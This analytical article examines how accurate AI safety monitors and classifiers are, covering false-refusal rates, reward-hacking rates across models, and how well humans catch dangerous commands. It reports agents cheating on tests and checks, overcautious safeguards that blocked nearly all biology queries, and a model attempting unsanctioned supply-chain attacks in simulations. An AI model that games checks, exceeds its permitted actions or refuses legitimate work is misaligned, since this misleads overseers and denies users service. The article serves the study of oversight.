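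The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused those actions or someone had flagged them later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might miss a larger share of those.

If one in 1,000 of the actions the monitor checks is dangerous, about 17% of its blocks are correct, and if one in 10,000 is, only 2% are. In Anthropic's system, these false alarms are tolerable because the agent usually finds another way to do the task, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

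### False refusals and alert volumes

Misuse classifiers screen for requests for help with things like weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's published figures for these classifiers and for auto mode have different denominators, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| System | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38% | Extra refusals of harmless queries |
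| Next-generation version | 0.05% | Harmless queries refused in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered, rightly or wrongly |
| Auto mode at Gusto, a customer | About 10% | Sessions with at least one blocked action |

Cutting the false refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% reduces false refusals from 3,800 to 500 per million harmless queries. But if 100 queries in a million were harmful and the classifier caught all of them, only about 17% of its refusals would be correct.

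Fable 5's rate was much higher because Anthropic chose a low threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block, and says the company made it larger than in any earlier launch. In late June, Anthropic added a classifier for a newly reported weakness, and this classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Under the cost rule, a company should accept a great many false alarms if a miss could help someone build a biological weapon. A blocked request usually goes to a less capable model, which inconveniences the user less than a refusal would.

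The average also hides which users get the most false alarms. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology student would have faced a false-positive rate close to 100%. Security researchers had similar complaints. SC Media quotes one at IBM who said the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", and another who said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with a classifier whose errors are concentrated in a few subjects.

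An August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The fall in false positives may differ slightly, because the fallback count includes any correct ones.

Anthropic's use of "false positive" also varies. The June post applies the term to harmless requests inside the safety margin. Anthropic's description of the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which would leave out harmless requests that it is meant to block. By that definition, Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

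None of these figures measures how many alerts reach a human reviewer, and companies seem to publish very little about that. If safeguards triggered in 5% of a million sessions and a person spent ten minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take more than 8,000 hours, so automatic responses must handle most alerts.

Alert volume is weak evidence of accuracy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the 10% of sessions that included a block at Gusto as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, 10% of entirely harmless sessions would include a block if each had about 26 checked actions.

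### The same flag on different models

Monitors also look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task but defeats the task's purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The security company Gray Swan publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models reward hack. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

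The table applies one imaginary monitor, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, to six of the models.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Share of flags that are correct | Cheating among unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 42% | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 89% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 95% | 2.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99% | 9.5% |
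| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 99% | 15% |

Most flags on GPT-6.2 Astra would be wrong, and almost all flags on Gemini 3.8 Flash would be right. If a company switched to a model that cheats less and judged the monitor by its share of correct flags, it would think the monitor had got worse. The more serious problem with Gemini 3.8 Flash is that about one in seven unflagged runs would still involve cheating.

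The rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. Across that range, 52% to 88% of the monitor's flags would be correct. The calculation also assumes that the monitor is equally accurate on every model, but a model that rarely cheats might do so in ways that are harder to recognise.

Any measured cheating rate depends on a detection method, which will make errors of its own. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared detection methods on programming problems where agents could easily cheat, such as by editing the test files. A language model acting as a judge was highly effective on clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. This removes false positives but doesn't find cheating that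 the detector missed, and NIST warns readers to treat its figures as detections rather than absolute claims about any model.

Human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in coding tasks. Software can then automatically check whether an agent took one. The benchmark can count only cheating that uses these planted opportunities.

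### Why test rates are not deployment rates

Using Gray Swan's percentages as base rates for a company's own agents would be a mistake. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it", and cheating rates vary enormously between tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

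The same models can cheat at very different rates depending on what they have seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In one setting, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work, while 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

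That last gap would mean that 99% of the imaginary monitor's flags are correct among agents with a cheating neighbour, and 65% among the others. A reviewer who has just confirmed one case should therefore take a flag on a neighbouring agent more seriously. A developer who tests agents one at a time could badly underestimate the base rate of cheating in a team.

Testers sometimes remove safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which researchers turned off the model's cybersecurity classifiers to see what it would attempt without them, and used other language models to simulate its environment. This is a sensible way to study the model's tendencies, but customers use the model with the classifiers on.

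Tests could overstate or understate how often a model cheats in ordinary work. A scenario designed to elicit cheating will usually produce more of it, while a model that detects a test may cheat less than it would elsewhere.

User reports can't show how often AI agents misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehavior, 121 of them rated severe, but nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of the sessions that went well. A company could estimate its own rate by having people review a random sample of sessions, including unflagged ones. But if one session in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none.

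### Do people read permission prompts?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier article by the company gave 93%. Anthropic reads the high rate as a sign that many people click without looking. It contrasts this with the agent's plans, which users reject 39% of the time.

The approval rate is poor evidence of whether users catch dangerous commands. Suppose users see a million prompts, of which 100 are dangerous, and they reject 3% of the harmless ones because they want something done differently. The approval rate is about 97% whether they catch all 100 dangerous commands or none. The comparison with plans doesn't help much, since people change plans for many reasons unrelated to danger.

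Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Fatigue seems to explain only part of this. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with habituation. But they were already missing five in six near the start, so they may never have been reading closely, or may not have recognised the danger. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, so developers might be more careful at work. The decline could also partly reflect a change in who was being measured, if people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

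Most prompts are probably harmless, which makes it reasonable on most days not to check them carefully, and most people probably don't. But this habit is dangerous when a prompt is harmful.

The results also show that a human check might add little to the classifier. Testers rejected 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 15%, but only six of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. Blocking every command that either the classifier or a tester rejected would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

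The experiment measured only misses, so it can't show whether people or the classifier would wrongly block more harmless commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for reached the level of damage to a live system in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Because the comparison included only flagged sessions, neither figure is a base rate for ordinary use.

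### What carries over to alert reviewers

Unlike a developer who clicks through prompts, a professional reviewer of AI alerts has the sole job of looking for harm, and a colleague can check the result. The closest evidence is the intrusion-alert experiment, in which people took longer over each alert when more of them were false. This finding probably applies to AI alert reviewers too, because their task is nearly the same.

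The low-prevalence effect probably applies to people who review AI sessions too, since it affects radiologists and other professional searchers. In the two-stage example, a reviewer would find harm in fewer than 1% of the sessions flagged by the first stage, but in 30% of those also flagged by the second. The second stage might therefore improve the reviewer's attention as well as reduce the workload, provided the two stages' errors aren't strongly correlated.

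It is less certain that reviewers would start dismissing correct alerts, as the airport screeners did. Screeners had a few seconds to judge a blurry shape, whereas a reviewer can read the transcript. But a transcript can run to hundreds of actions, and a reviewer with a long queue may guess from the first page. I know of no reason to expect the screeners' exact numbers to apply to reviewers.

The phishing trials also don't show whether a written explanation from the classifier would help. In those trials, explanations stopped people about equally often whether the warning was right or wrong, and a reviewer might likewise accept a plausible explanation for flagging a harmless session.

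A model reviewer avoids some human weaknesses. Auto mode's block rate, for example, stayed flat however long the session ran. But a model may miss what the first stage misses, and findings about human attention don't cover that risk.

A company could directly measure how often its reviewers catch harmful sessions by adding known examples to the queue, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted sessions, their estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a plausible range from 67% to 89%. This estimate would apply only to the kinds of harm included in the planted sessions. Planting also makes harm less rare in the queue, which may keep reviewers alert.
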